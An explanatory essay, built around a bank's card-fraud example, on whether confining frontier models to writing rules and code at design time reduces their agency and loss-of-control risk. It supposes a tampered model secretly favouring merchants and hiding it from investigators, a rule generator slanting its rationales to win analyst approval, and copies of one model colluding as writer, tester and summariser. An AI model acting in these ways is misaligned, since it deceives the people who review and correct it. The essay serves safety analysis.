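# Whether using a frontier AI model only at design time limits its agency

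## What does it mean to use a frontier model only at design time?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current ones are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can read and write text, including computer code. An organisation can send every case to the model and act on its answers, or it can have the model write a program that handles the cases and then run that program without the model. Some people propose restricting the most capable models to writing programs, because a model that never handles a live case seems easier to control. Whether such a model also has less agency (the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own choices) or poses less danger depends on exactly what the restriction forbids.

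### A bank with two options

Take a bank that wants to stop card fraud. Payments arrive around the clock, and the bank has a second or two to allow or block each one.

The bank could let a model judge each payment. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) built such a system in *SR-Fraud* and tested it by replaying 16,140 past transactions from a real payment stream. For every payment, the model received the transaction's details, up to 15 earlier transactions by the same customer and a summary of how quickly they had followed one another. It rated the payment from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 meant a block. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the median call took about 1.3 seconds, and a call cost 1.82 cents. The advantage is flexibility. When 206 coordinated frauds hit in the eighth week, the model's catch rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of a conventional classifier trained on earlier months, although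 nobody had shown the model an example of the attack.

The bank could also have a model write fraud rules. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at eBay gave three language models a summary of an existing fraud detector, including the signals it underweighted, and asked each for ten batches of 50 rules. One rule picks out payments from certain buyer segments to a shipping address with unusually many failed attempts in the past 14 days, because someone may be testing stolen cards there. Ordinary code then discarded every rule that did not match extra fraud in past data, gave the rest weights and froze them. No language model ran after that. In a replay of seven later months, adding the frozen rules to the old detector raised precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraud) by 5.64 percentage points at the same recall (the share of fraud caught).

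The replay was offline, and eBay had not used the rules on live payments. On eBay's experimental dataset, scoring payments by the rules alone, without the old detector, lowered precision by about 24 points at equal recall. A bank can run its rules without a language model, but this evidence suggests it should keep its other detection software.

The bank's second option supplies most of the vocabulary. A frontier model that writes the rules is a *generator*. The rule set is an *artifact*, a word that covers any program, rule set or small model that a frontier model writes and that then runs without it. *Design time* is the period in which people and models write, test and revise the artifact; *run time* is the period in which the finished system handles live cases. *Deployment* means putting a system to work on live cases, and one always has to ask which system. In the rule-writing bank, the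 artifact goes into deployment and the model does not. (The models at eBay were modest open-weight ones with 27 to 35 billion parameters, well short of the frontier, but the division of labour is the same.)

### Compiled AI: a definition and a test

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, give the design-time arrangement a definition, with healthcare paperwork as their main use. A system counts as compiled AI if it has three properties:

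1. The model runs once, when it generates the code, and not for each transaction.
2. The control plane, meaning the code that determines which step comes next, makes no model calls. Any call left at run time is a bounded one, for a narrow subtask and in a format that the designers fix beforehand.
3. Every artifact passes several stages of validation before deployment.

Validation has four stages. A security stage scans the code for known weaknesses, such as openings for database attacks or exposed passwords. A syntax stage parses it and checks its types. An execution stage runs it on test inputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. An accuracy stage compares its output with known correct answers. If the code fails a stage, the system sends the errors back to the model and asks for new code. The model may therefore be called several times, so "once" in the definition means "before the transactions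 start".

The accuracy stage matters most for the bank because it requires knowing the right answers. The bank learns which past payments were fraudulent only after customers dispute them, which takes weeks.

Trooskens and colleagues tested the idea on function calling, where a system must turn a request in ordinary language into a call to the right software function with the right inputs. Of 400 tasks, 384 (96%) produced a correct artifact. The artifacts for the other 16 failed at the accuracy stage, before deployment. Without that stage, they would have run without errors but returned wrong values.

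Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text. Asking the model directly (Claude Opus 4.5, also from Anthropic) took 552 tokens per transaction. The code therefore uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions, and at 1,000 transactions it uses 9,600 tokens against 552,000, about 57 times fewer. These figures are extrapolated from a per-call average and apply only where the same job recurs. The paper's dollar figures ($555 a month against $22,000 at a million transactions) are less reliable because they price Opus at three times the rate that Tan and colleagues list.

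### Where the boundary loosens

Invoices are messier than function calls. On a set of 5,680 invoices, artifacts that used only fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% when the model read each invoice itself. Trooskens and colleagues therefore had the artifact's fixed code run the overall process and call the model for each extraction step, with the prompt, output format and trigger all set at design time. This version also extracted 80.0% of the key fields correctly. It scored 80.4% on line items, compared with 74.5% for the model reading each invoice itself, and took less than half the median time.

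That is a good engineering result, but a model now runs on every live case. The paper treats these calls as consistent with the definition because the model fills in fields and the code makes the decisions. But in its worked example, a program that approves or refuses insurance cover for a diabetes drug, a field the model fills in can decide the case. The model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields, and fixed code applies the coverage rule, which approves anyone whose chart shows type 2 diabetes. The program checks the blood-sugar and body-mass figures for plausibility but doesn't check the diabetes field, so a yes from the model there is enough for approval. The bank would have the same problem if its rule set called a model to label each merchant's description as "ordinary" or "suspicious" and one rule blocked everything labeled suspicious.

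The line can also move over time. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes how engineers at Bloomberg shifted it in both directions during one project to migrate old code. When they switched to a stronger model, they relaxed some of the fixed preprocessing that had compensated for the weaker one. They also moved a classification step from the model to a lookup registry. Throughout, they allowed the model a larger role in writing changes but not in verifying them.

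### Metadata-Driven AI: the same split for another reason

Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, arrive at a similar design because, to protect privacy, they want language models to help analyse data without receiving it. In their small example, a user has a 1.2-megabyte table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and wants to know which species did the most costly damage. The user's software sends the generator a 4-kilobyte description of the table, containing column names, types, ranges and lists of categories. The generator returns a short program, which runs on the user's own machine. The user keeps the program and applies it to next year's file without calling the model again.

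In one of their applications, a wealth-management firm had to extract portfolio positions from statements from many banks, each with its own layout. An administrator loads one sample statement, the generator writes an extractor, and the administrator describes any errors in plain language. A difficult layout takes two to four requests. The extractor then handles every later statement from that bank without a model until the bank changes its format. The generator was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model. A smaller model in the same family kept selecting rows by keywords in their labels, which can mistake a holding such as TotalEnergies for a total. On three simple table tasks, though, a model small enough to run on a laptop passed every run.

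Pawlak and colleagues restrict what the generator can read. This protects the customers' data and, as a side effect, gives the generator less information about the cases its program will handle, but it does not by itself limit what the generator can do.

### Three regimes of writing

"The model writes the rules" can describe a short, one-time task or ongoing work. The useful distinction is what feedback, if any, the model receives after writing the rules.

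In *one-shot writing*, the model gets no feedback on what it wrote. In the eBay experiment, each pass was a single prompt and a single reply, and the models were never told which of their rules had survived the screening.

In *writing with repeated tests and revisions*, the generator gets test results and tries again. Compiled AI does this whenever a check fails. *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes revision central. Its system uses a language model to profile a fraud dataset, write a first program that trains a classifier, and improve that program over a limited number of rounds. In each round, one model call criticizes the current program and another edits the code accordingly. The system runs the new program, scores it on held-out data and adds the score to a history that informs the next criticism. It keeps the best-scoring version. A bank that worked like this would give the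 generator the results of testing its draft rules on last year's payments, and would stop when the rules were good enough.

*Standing regeneration* has no such end. The generator keeps writing new versions for as long as the system is in use, and the time between versions is the *regeneration interval*. The SR-Fraud system has a loop of this kind. Every week a model reads the mistakes whose true outcomes are now known and proposes ingredients for new rules. A fixed program combines the ingredients, tests the combinations against past outcomes and admits at most five new rules. Over the nine-week replay with Sonnet 4.6, the program ran 9,789 checks and passed ten candidates. It added eight rules and removed two. SR-Fraud as a whole is not a design-time system, because a model also judged every payment, but a bank could use the weekly loop to update a rule set that judges payments without a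 model. *Djinnlang* (2026), a proposal for a programming language with a language model inside its compiler, would allow even shorter intervals. Programmers would keep only the specification, and the model could rewrite the code from it at any time.

Moving from revision to ongoing regeneration changes the source of the feedback. A generator that revises against last year's payments works from a fixed record, while one that gets this week's results gets data shaped by how customers and criminals reacted to its last version. Qu and colleagues say their offline replay cannot capture this effect. How short the interval can get before the bank is in effect running the model again is a separate, quantitative question.

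### Three meanings of "confined"

People who say that a model is confined to design time may have any of three conditions in mind, and the conditions come apart.

Using a frontier model only at design time can mean that the finished system makes no model calls at run time. Anyone can check this by searching the artifact for calls. The function-calling version of Compiled AI meets this condition, but the invoice version does not.

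**The generator affects the world only through the artifact.** This condition covers every channel open to the generator, including those at design time, and it is much harder to establish. A generator that can email the fraud team or edit a shared database has other ways to affect the bank's customers. Even a generator that only writes can affect them in a small way. The eBay models attached a name and a rationale to each rule, and Pawlak and colleagues' generator returns an explanation along with its program. These words never execute, but a reviewer reads them and may approve a rule because of them.

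The eBay models had no tools while writing. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a system, built by the company Sublime Security, that writes rules for catching malicious email. It searches the company's existing rules, examines how a draft performs and revises it until the results are acceptable. A bank could go further and give its rule generator a command line, internet access and full access to its test servers, and the finished rule set would still contain no model calls.

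*Design-time confinement*, as usually proposed, combines the first two conditions: the generator works only at design time, and it affects live cases only through its artifacts. It doesn't limit the generator's tools, so a bank can follow the rule fully while using anything from a single prompt to a long-running agent with wide access.

### Why people expect safety from this

The safety argument for using a model only at design time starts with inspection. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers (the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run), treats a generated script as more trustworthy than direct model output because people can inspect, verify and reuse it. Trooskens and colleagues add that each decision traces back to a line of code, and that outsiders get fewer chances to slip instructions into a model's input. *Reinforcement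 Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) claims transparency for run-time judging too, because a model that reasons in plain words lets analysts examine why it flagged a payment. But a bank may not have time to wait for that reasoning. Tan and colleagues' judge outputs only a score because a version that reasoned first took a median of 47 seconds.

These engineers had faulty code, erratic output and outside attackers in mind. The argument about agency adds that a model that writes rules in March makes no choices about a payment in June, so it has fewer chances to pursue a goal. Which parts of agency this removes needs separate analysis, but there are two reasons to doubt that it removes enough. First, writing a good artifact may itself take long planning and search, especially if the bank wants a new one every week, and the restriction would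 then leave much of the model's agency intact. Second, the danger may move from deployment to development. A model with tools, test data and the trust of the people around it could do harm while writing the artifact, and the AI company that built the model could face the same problem earlier, while training and testing it.

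## Which parts of agency does the restriction remove?

Researchers mostly treat the agency of AI systems as a matter of degree with several components, but they disagree about what the components are. A restriction can therefore lower a model's agency on one account of agency and leave it unchanged on another. On each account, the bank has to assess three things: the frontier model when it judges every payment, the same model when it works as a generator and writes the fraud rules, and the finished rule set. The rule set isn't an agent on any of the accounts below, but it doesn't follow that the model that wrote it isn't one.

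### Four characteristics

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and non-agents. They name four characteristics and count a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
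- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

To write a literature review with a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A system that takes only the topic and returns the review is more agentic, because the user neither needs to specify the relevant papers nor has the chance to.

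When the model judges payments, it has some discretion because nobody specifies what fraud looks like, but it must answer with a number from 1 to 5. Its impact is direct, since a 4 or 5 blocks the payment without a person stepping in. It acts as if trained to catch fraud, which is a quantifiable objective. It does almost no long-term planning, because each payment arrives in a separate prompt and no rating depends on the previous one.

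Underspecification goes up when the bank moves the model to design time, because the generator has more choices to make. The eBay models had to decide which signals to combine, where to set the thresholds and which customers to single out. Goal-directedness stays about the same, but is easier to see if the generator receives a score for each draft and keeps trying to raise it. Long-term planning is low for a single prompt and reply, but rises once the generator tests and revises, since each edit then depends on how the last one turned out.

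Chan and colleagues define directness of impact by human mediation, so it falls only if a person stands between the generator and the customer. A fraud analyst who reads and approves each rule provides that mediation. But at eBay ordinary code screened the rules, and in SR-Fraud's weekly loop a fixed program decided which ones to admit. A bank that copied either design and connected the output straight to live payments would put a delay and a filter, but no person, between the generator and its customers.

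The rule set has almost the opposite profile. It leaves nothing underspecified and does no planning, but it blocks payments directly, all day. It resembles the factory robots that Chan and colleagues describe. Many of these run for long periods without an operator, which makes them autonomous, but they lack agency because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. The comparison slightly understates the rule set's effects, since a wrongly blocked payment can leave someone unable to buy medicine. That is a harm of automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to decide things without human intervention, which Chan and colleagues note can cause diffuse, long-term harm similar to what they expect from more agentic systems.

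### Affordances, goals and intelligence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more dramatic danger, the loss of human control over very capable AI. It describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the scope of a system's possible actions, and so its capacity to bring about outcomes. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome has zero affordances, because they may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Goal-directedness is the drive to pursue goals, which means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning.

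Restricting a model to design time limits its affordances, the actions available to it. The generator lacks the judging model's ability to block or allow payments as they happen. It still controls the text of its rules and the explanations it attaches to them, and it can use whatever tools the bank allows while it writes.

The restriction doesn't reduce intelligence, since the model is the same. In practice, the generator can use more of its intelligence because no customer is waiting for its answer. The fraud judge that Tan and colleagues built had no time to reason before it answered.

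Bengio and colleagues don't consider a classifier goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but they say a classifier that artificially puts twice as much weight on one class as on another does have a preference. Banks usually weigh a missed fraud differently from a wrongly blocked customer, so a bank's rule set can have a preference in this limited sense, though it can't pursue that preference beyond the next payment. Using the language model only at design time doesn't change where its own goals come from. Developers make language models goal-directed by tuning them to follow instructions and by reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on human ratings of their replies, and even an untuned model can act on goals that someone writes into its prompt.

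### Agency as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

In the smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can head left or right, but the squares are icy and it slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the change heads left, and that switch marks it as an agent. A mouse that has already settled on "right" and cannot revise still heads right, and gets the cheese with probability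 0.30.

These mice differ in when the change comes. Kenton and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the system learns of the change before it settles its policy, and *post-policy* if the change arrives too late for it to adapt. A thermostat is a borderline case. If the heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues hold that the frozen policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

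Suppose the bank changes what a block does. Instead of refusing the payment, a block now sends the customer a text message, and the customer can approve the payment with one tap. A false alarm then does very little harm, so it makes sense to block far more freely. The existing rule set keeps applying the same criteria. The judging model can adjust from the first payment after the change, provided somebody mentions the change in its prompt. The generator can adjust only in the next version of the rules.

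On this account, the rule-writing bank still has an agent, made up of the generator and the rule set together. It adapts once per regeneration interval instead of payment by payment. This fits the argument by Kenton and colleagues that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that creates a system, because simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from it.

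*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a system that deliberately confines its adaptation to written rules. A language model investigates business software by changing a field in a record and looking for changes it did not make. If editing the quantity on an order line also alters the total, a rule probably links the two. The model writes down each pattern as a condition and the change that follows, and it adds, refines and retires rules as the software's behaviour shifts. The language model itself stays fixed. These rules predict what the software will do and decide nothing about customers, but as at the bank, the rules cannot adapt on their own and the process that edits them can.

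Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the causal definition into a scale based on how a system generates actions toward an objective, how well it represents the link between actions and outcomes, and how it adapts when that link changes. A thermostat is at the bottom because it only reacts, has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt. The rule set belongs beside it. They rank a language model higher because it adapts to what it reads during a session, but they credit it only with representing correlations between prompts and responses, not with understanding what its actions would cause. That seems low for a generator that can run a draft rule on last year's payments and see which ones it would have blocked. Their broader thesis, that a system can have more agency than its parts have separately, supports treating the generator and the rule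 set as one unit.

The causal account also includes a method for identifying a system's goals. If the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. A bank could test a generator the same way. It would tell the generator that harm to wrongly blocked customers no longer affects the score its rules receive, then vary the severity of that harm and check whether the rules still change. If they don't, the generator was avoiding the harm only for the sake of the score. The proof that this method works assumes that the system knows about each change and responds optimally, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

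### The components side by side

| Component | Model judging each payment | Generator writing rules | Finished rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification (Chan and colleagues) | Moderate: weighs the evidence freely, answers from 1 to 5 | Higher: picks signals, thresholds and exceptions | None |
| Directness of impact (Chan and colleagues) | High | Low if a person approves the rules; otherwise delayed and filtered | High |
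| Long-term planning (Chan and colleagues) | Almost none | Low for one prompt, higher with tests and revisions | None |
| Goal-directedness (Chan and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues) | Present | Present, often with an explicit score | At most a fixed weighting of errors |
| Affordances (Bengio and colleagues) | Can block or allow any live payment | Rule text, explanations and any tools used while writing | Can block or allow any live payment |
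| Intelligence (Bengio and colleagues) | The model's, within a second or two | The model's, with time to reason | Almost none |
| Adapts if its actions have new effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes, from the next payment, if told | Yes, from the next version, if told | No |

Confining the model to design time reduces its affordances, and also reduces the directness of its impact where a person approves the rules. Its underspecification and planning can increase. The powers the model loses pass to the rule set.

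### The case for separating writing from acting

Losing affordances and directness may still reduce a system's agency substantially. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) asked whether even a superintelligent system could safely provide design and planning services. He conceded that a useful design system has to model the world, formulate plans and talk to people, which are the characteristics that make an AI hazardous in classic catastrophe scenarios.

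Drexler's answer was to break design work into its component tasks. One component talks to the client, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and a further screening compares the survivors before anyone builds one. Each task applies limited materials, time and money to goals limited in space, time and value. No component has the job of improving itself or steering the world, and one that put effort into either would do worse at its task, so developers who select for performance would tend to remove it. He also thinks human oversight needn't slow this down, because finding out what people want is part of the design job.

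A request for 50 fraud rules fits this description well. The bank can limit the number of tokens, specify the output format, score the rules on last year's payments, and then stop.

In a later essay Drexler called this kind of arrangement the *open agency* model. He contrasted it with the familiar picture of a single opaque agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and carries out its plans itself. In an open agency, people supply goals as prompts, and generative models produce a range of proposals, most of which go unused. A varied set of critics helps people choose among the proposals. Separate task-focused systems then carry out the chosen one in small steps, under schedules and budgets, while feedback from monitors informs the next revision.

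The gain he emphasises most is that plans exist outside the model. A plan that one system hands to another has to be in a form the recipient can carry out, so people can at least try to read it, and they can reject it if it is poorly explained. He also points out that a goal-driven agent may defend its goals against change, whereas a planning model takes its next goal from the next prompt. Methods for making AI systems do what people intend are imperfect, but he expects separate roles to make these methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic.

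A generator could still influence the analyst who approves its rules, for instance by writing a slanted rationale. Drexler addressed this in 2019 by distinguishing two objectives. Let V be the value to the bank of adopting a rule set, V₀ the value of leaving things as they are, and p the probability of adoption. An adviser that optimises for results maximises p × V + (1 − p) × V₀, so it can raise its expected score by persuading the analyst to adopt rules that improve on the status quo. If the rules would save $1 million and a favourable write-up raises the chance of adoption from 50% to 90%, the write-up is worth $400,000 in expectation. An adviser that optimises for results *given* adoption maximises only V, which the write-up doesn't change.

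The bank should therefore score drafts on past payments, whether or not it later uses those drafts, and it should never reward a generator for the number of rules that analysts accept. Drexler himself expected competition to discourage this, because systems that give appealing advice win customers even when the advice is bad.

The generator also loses the ability to react to events between versions of the rule set. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it favours a certain group of merchants. If the model judges payments live, it can approve only those that look unremarkable, and if signs of an investigation reach its prompts, it can stop favouring the merchants until the investigation ends. If it only writes rules, it has to put the favour into the rule set in March, without having seen June's payments, and it can't withdraw the favour when an analyst gets suspicious. In the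 terms of Kenton and colleagues, whatever the bank does between two versions is a post-policy intervention for the rule set, which greatly helps an investigator.

The generator can still prepare for resistance in advance. Drexler observed that a slow strategy may contain fast conditional responses. Planners revised American nuclear strategy over decades, for example, but it still provides for a swift counterstrike. A rule set can likewise include a line that tightens the treatment of the favoured merchants whenever manual reviews of them pass a threshold. But the generator has to foresee the resistance, and the analyst can read its planned response in the rules.

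The generator also loses speed, but this matters less than it may seem because an artifact can act quickly without the model. Drexler expected direct AI control to win out where seconds count, as in missile guidance and financial trading, and expected people to keep strategic decisions, where they have time to choose among options that an AI suggests. Card fraud seems to be a case where seconds count, but the bank can leave payments to the rules and treat writing the rules as the strategic part. Novelty, such as the unfamiliar attack in the SR-Fraud replay, is a stronger reason than speed to put the model back on live payments.

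### Separate roles, same competence

Drexler attached a caution to his model: "division of labor does not imply division of competence". An open agency describes roles, and a large, arbitrarily capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. So the arrangement limits what the generator may do and leaves untouched what it is able to do. Whatever skill at deception, hacking or planning the model has, it brings to the writing of fraud rules. (Whether such skill brings goals of the model's own is a separate matter.)

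Safety therefore depends on the other roles, particularly the critics. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, but design-time confinement requires neither. A bank can comply fully while the generator writes the rules, a copy of the same model writes the tests, and another copy summarises the results for a busy analyst. All three would have the same blind spots, and if the model has a hidden aim, they may share that too. Drexler argued in 2019 that deceptive collusion among AI systems would need peculiar and fragile preconditions. He may well be right about a varied collection of systems, but those preconditions are considerably less unusual among copies of a single model.

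Confinement separates writing from acting, which is one of the separations in the open agency model, but the bank has to build the others.

### One artifact, a million payments

Moving a decision into an artifact also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose the bank handles a million payments, and the model judging them has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The bank should expect 10,000 mistakes, and the actual number will nearly always be within about 300 of that. Suppose instead that 100 rules each cover 10,000 payments, and each rule has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about all of them. The expected number of mistakes is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is about 100 times as large, with a 37% chance of no mistakes and an 8% chance of 30,000 or more.

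These numbers overstate the contrast, because a language model's errors aren't independent either. A model that misreads one kind of merchant tends to misread the next merchant of that kind. But a fixed program's errors still repeat more consistently. A program that gives a wrong value for an input, like the ones Trooskens and colleagues caught before deployment, gives it every time that input recurs.

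Correlated errors are easier to notice and fix. If a fixed rule set mishandles ten thousand customers in the same way, their shared complaint attracts attention, and one edit fixes all their cases. A model that judges each case may make scattered mistakes that never form a pattern anyone notices. But fixed rules are a disadvantage against criminals, because anyone who finds a gap can exploit it repeatedly until the next version.

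The same trade-off applies to a generator with harmful goals, which gets a few large opportunities to do damage where a judging model gets a million smaller ones. A judging model could wrong one customer on one day and the incident would look like noise, whereas a generator would need a written rule that describes that customer. But a single bad rule that gets past review harms everyone it covers, with no further action by the generator.

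The accidental damage does not require agency. Chan and colleagues explicitly separate agency from mistakes and bugs, and Bengio and colleagues write about loss of control. A bank can make its system less agentic by every account above and still suffer more accidental damage in a given year.

### How low do affordances have to go?

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three of their pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. This is the best theoretical support for design-time confinement. If the claim holds, a bank that took away the generator's affordances would not need to worry about its goals. That would matter because, by their account, nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour.

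However, the claim is about *eliminating* a pillar, and confinement only lowers one. The argument is also conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and its proponents don't rely on it alone. Their proposed question-answering system, Scientist AI, constrains both affordances and goal-directedness because, they argue, agency comes in degrees and safety therefore needs redundancy.

The Scientist AI proposal sets a demanding standard for minimising affordances. The system would output only the probability that an answer is true, and its training would aim at the single correct probability given its theories of the world. If training worked perfectly, the system would have no freedom to choose between outputs, and so could not pick one to steer the world in a particular direction. A generator that writes fraud rules does have that freedom. If a thousand different rule sets would all pass the bank's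 tests, the tests don't determine which one the generator picks. The eBay models had this kind of freedom with every batch they wrote.

A bank can greatly reduce the generator's freedom, without eliminating it, by taking only ingredients for rules, as SR-Fraud's weekly loop does, instead of finished rules. At the other extreme, it could ask for a script and run it with administrator privileges. Both arrangements satisfy design-time confinement. In effect, the generator has every power that its artifact has, and confining the model to design time does not limit those powers.

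Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI in a sandbox still has some affordances through its interactions with human operators. They say an oracle, a system that only answers questions, can also count as an agent that acts indirectly, because its answers inform what users do. They add that risks may return when people ask such a system for plans of action, even if it has no formal reward to pursue. A rule set is a plan of action, and the bank's computers carry it out without anyone's approval.

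Using the model repeatedly adds more agency. Bengio and colleagues describe ways a user might turn Scientist AI into an agent, intentionally or inadvertently, for example with a program that keeps asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers, and feeds in new observations. Standing regeneration is the same loop with weekly requests for better fraud rules in place of the questions. A bank that wants to know how much its generator can do therefore has to assess the whole series of versions, because a year of them may be harmful even if any single version is harmless.

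A more capable model can also do more through the same channel. Bengio and colleagues remark that internet access may seem to allow only a narrow set of actions until people consider what human hackers have done with it, and that skills such as persuasion and hacking open up a richer set of actions through people and computer systems. Similarly, a page of explanatory text gives a skilled writer more influence than a poor one. The level at which affordances are low enough therefore falls as models improve, which complicates the proposal because it restricts only the most capable models.

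By the redundancy argument, the bank should lower another pillar as well if affordances can't reach zero. It has little control over the model's goals, so it would have to lower intelligence. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can restrict agency by keeping a system narrow, for instance by training it on a limited dataset. For a generator, the simplest equivalent is to use a weaker model. The eBay models were far from the frontier, and their rules still improved the old detector. If a weaker model's rules are good enough, the bank can limit both intelligence and affordances. Otherwise, it is relying on low affordances alone.

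## How much planning and search does it take to write an artifact?

Whether a bank can get by with a weaker generator depends on how much of the work the generator has to organise itself. The generator, an ordinary program or a person has to decide what to try next, which data to look at, whether a draft is any good and when to stop. Two research groups built systems in 2026 that write small, readable predictive models, and they divided these decisions in nearly opposite ways.

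### A loop that runs until someone stops it

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) left most of the decisions to a language model. They wanted new methods for predicting a number from a table of data, each a Python program that learns from a table, makes predictions and prints a description of what it has learned. To develop these methods, they used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are language models with access to files and a command line.

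The agent may change only one file. In each round, it edits the program to try a new idea, runs two evaluations, checks whether the scores improved, and saves the scores and the code. A file listing every attempt, with its idea and scores, serves as the agent's memory. From the start, that file also contains the scores of existing methods, which the agent has to beat. The prompt asks for new methods, forbids merely tuning a known one, and includes the instruction "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". If the agent stopped anyway, the system automatically sent it "Continue". The researchers typically ended a run after 50 to 200 rounds.

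The first evaluation trains the program on 65 datasets and ranks its errors against those of other methods. The second tests readability, with a language model as the reader. The program learns from made-up data and prints its description, and the language model has to answer questions from that text alone, such as what the program would predict for a given input. The agent used 43 of these tests while it worked, and the researchers held back another 157 for later.

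Nine runs produced 467 working programs, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing methods. They ranked accuracy from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and measured readability as the share of the 157 held-back tests that the reader passed. The most accurate existing method, a pretrained neural network called TabPFN, had an accuracy rank of 0.16 and a readability of 0.17. The most readable existing methods scored just under 0.7 on readability but ranked 0.60 or worse on accuracy. One of Claude Code's programs, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, with a rank of 0.19, and more readable than every existing method, with a score of 0.71.

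Some of that readability comes from presentation. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but runs a more precise formula, so a reader sees only an approximation of the program. Singh and colleagues also didn't test whether people find the descriptions readable. Both are serious gaps for a bank whose analysts have to approve the rules.

The runs generated about 70 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 for each working program. Trooskens and colleagues needed 9,600 tokens to write their function-calling code. The tasks are very different, but most of the gap probably comes from searching when nobody knows what a good answer looks like. Luck also mattered, since three runs with the same model and effort setting, and only small changes to the prompt, differed about as much as runs with different agents or effort settings.

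In Chan and colleagues' terms, this agent's task is highly underspecified and each step depends on earlier ones. People chose the goal, the tests and the stopping point, and the model decided nearly everything else, all at design time.

### One rule at a time

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which an ordinary program makes most of the decisions. CLIPPER is a *harness*, code that surrounds a language model and controls what it sees and when it runs. It adapts SLIPPER, a rule-learning method from 1999 that used no language model.

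Suppose the bank has *n* past payments, each labelled as fraud or honest. The harness gives every payment a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round it draws at most 100 payments, favouring those with more weight, shows them to the model and asks for one rule. The rule is a short Python function with a few conditions that must all hold. The harness then tests the rule on all *n* payments. If *p* is the total weight of the frauds that the rule covers, and *q* the total weight of the honest payments it covers, the rule gets a vote of

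α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n),

where ε is there to prevent division by zero. The harness multiplies the weight of each covered fraud by e^(−α) and that of each covered honest payment by e^α, then rescales. If *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.05, α is about 0.69, so the covered frauds lose half their weight and the wrongly covered honest payments double theirs. The next sample therefore leans towards the frauds that the rules still miss and the customers they wrongly flag.

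The harness rejects any rule that does no better than giving the same answer every time, and it sets the number of rounds from a trial run of the older method. The finished rule set adds the votes of all matching rules to a default score and flags the payment if the total is positive, without running a language model. While writing, the model only has to plan the current rule, because the harness keeps track of the rest.

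The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap and fast Google model, on tables such as records of which clients took up a bank's offer. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5%, against 23.4% for SLIPPER when it was also limited to samples of 100. Part of the model's advantage is background knowledge, since replacing the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes raised the error by about one percentage point.

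Asking for everything at once worked worse. With the same model and 1,200 examples, a single request for a complete classifier gave an error of 24.8%, against 22.4% for rule-by-rule writing. (The single request also used less computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in steps.)

Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, which could read all the data and write and run their own code. The table shows the error with 250 training examples, averaged over three runs.

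| Model | As a free coding agent | Inside CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Sol (OpenAI) | 22.9% | not reported |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 23.0% | not reported |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 24.0% | 24.8% |
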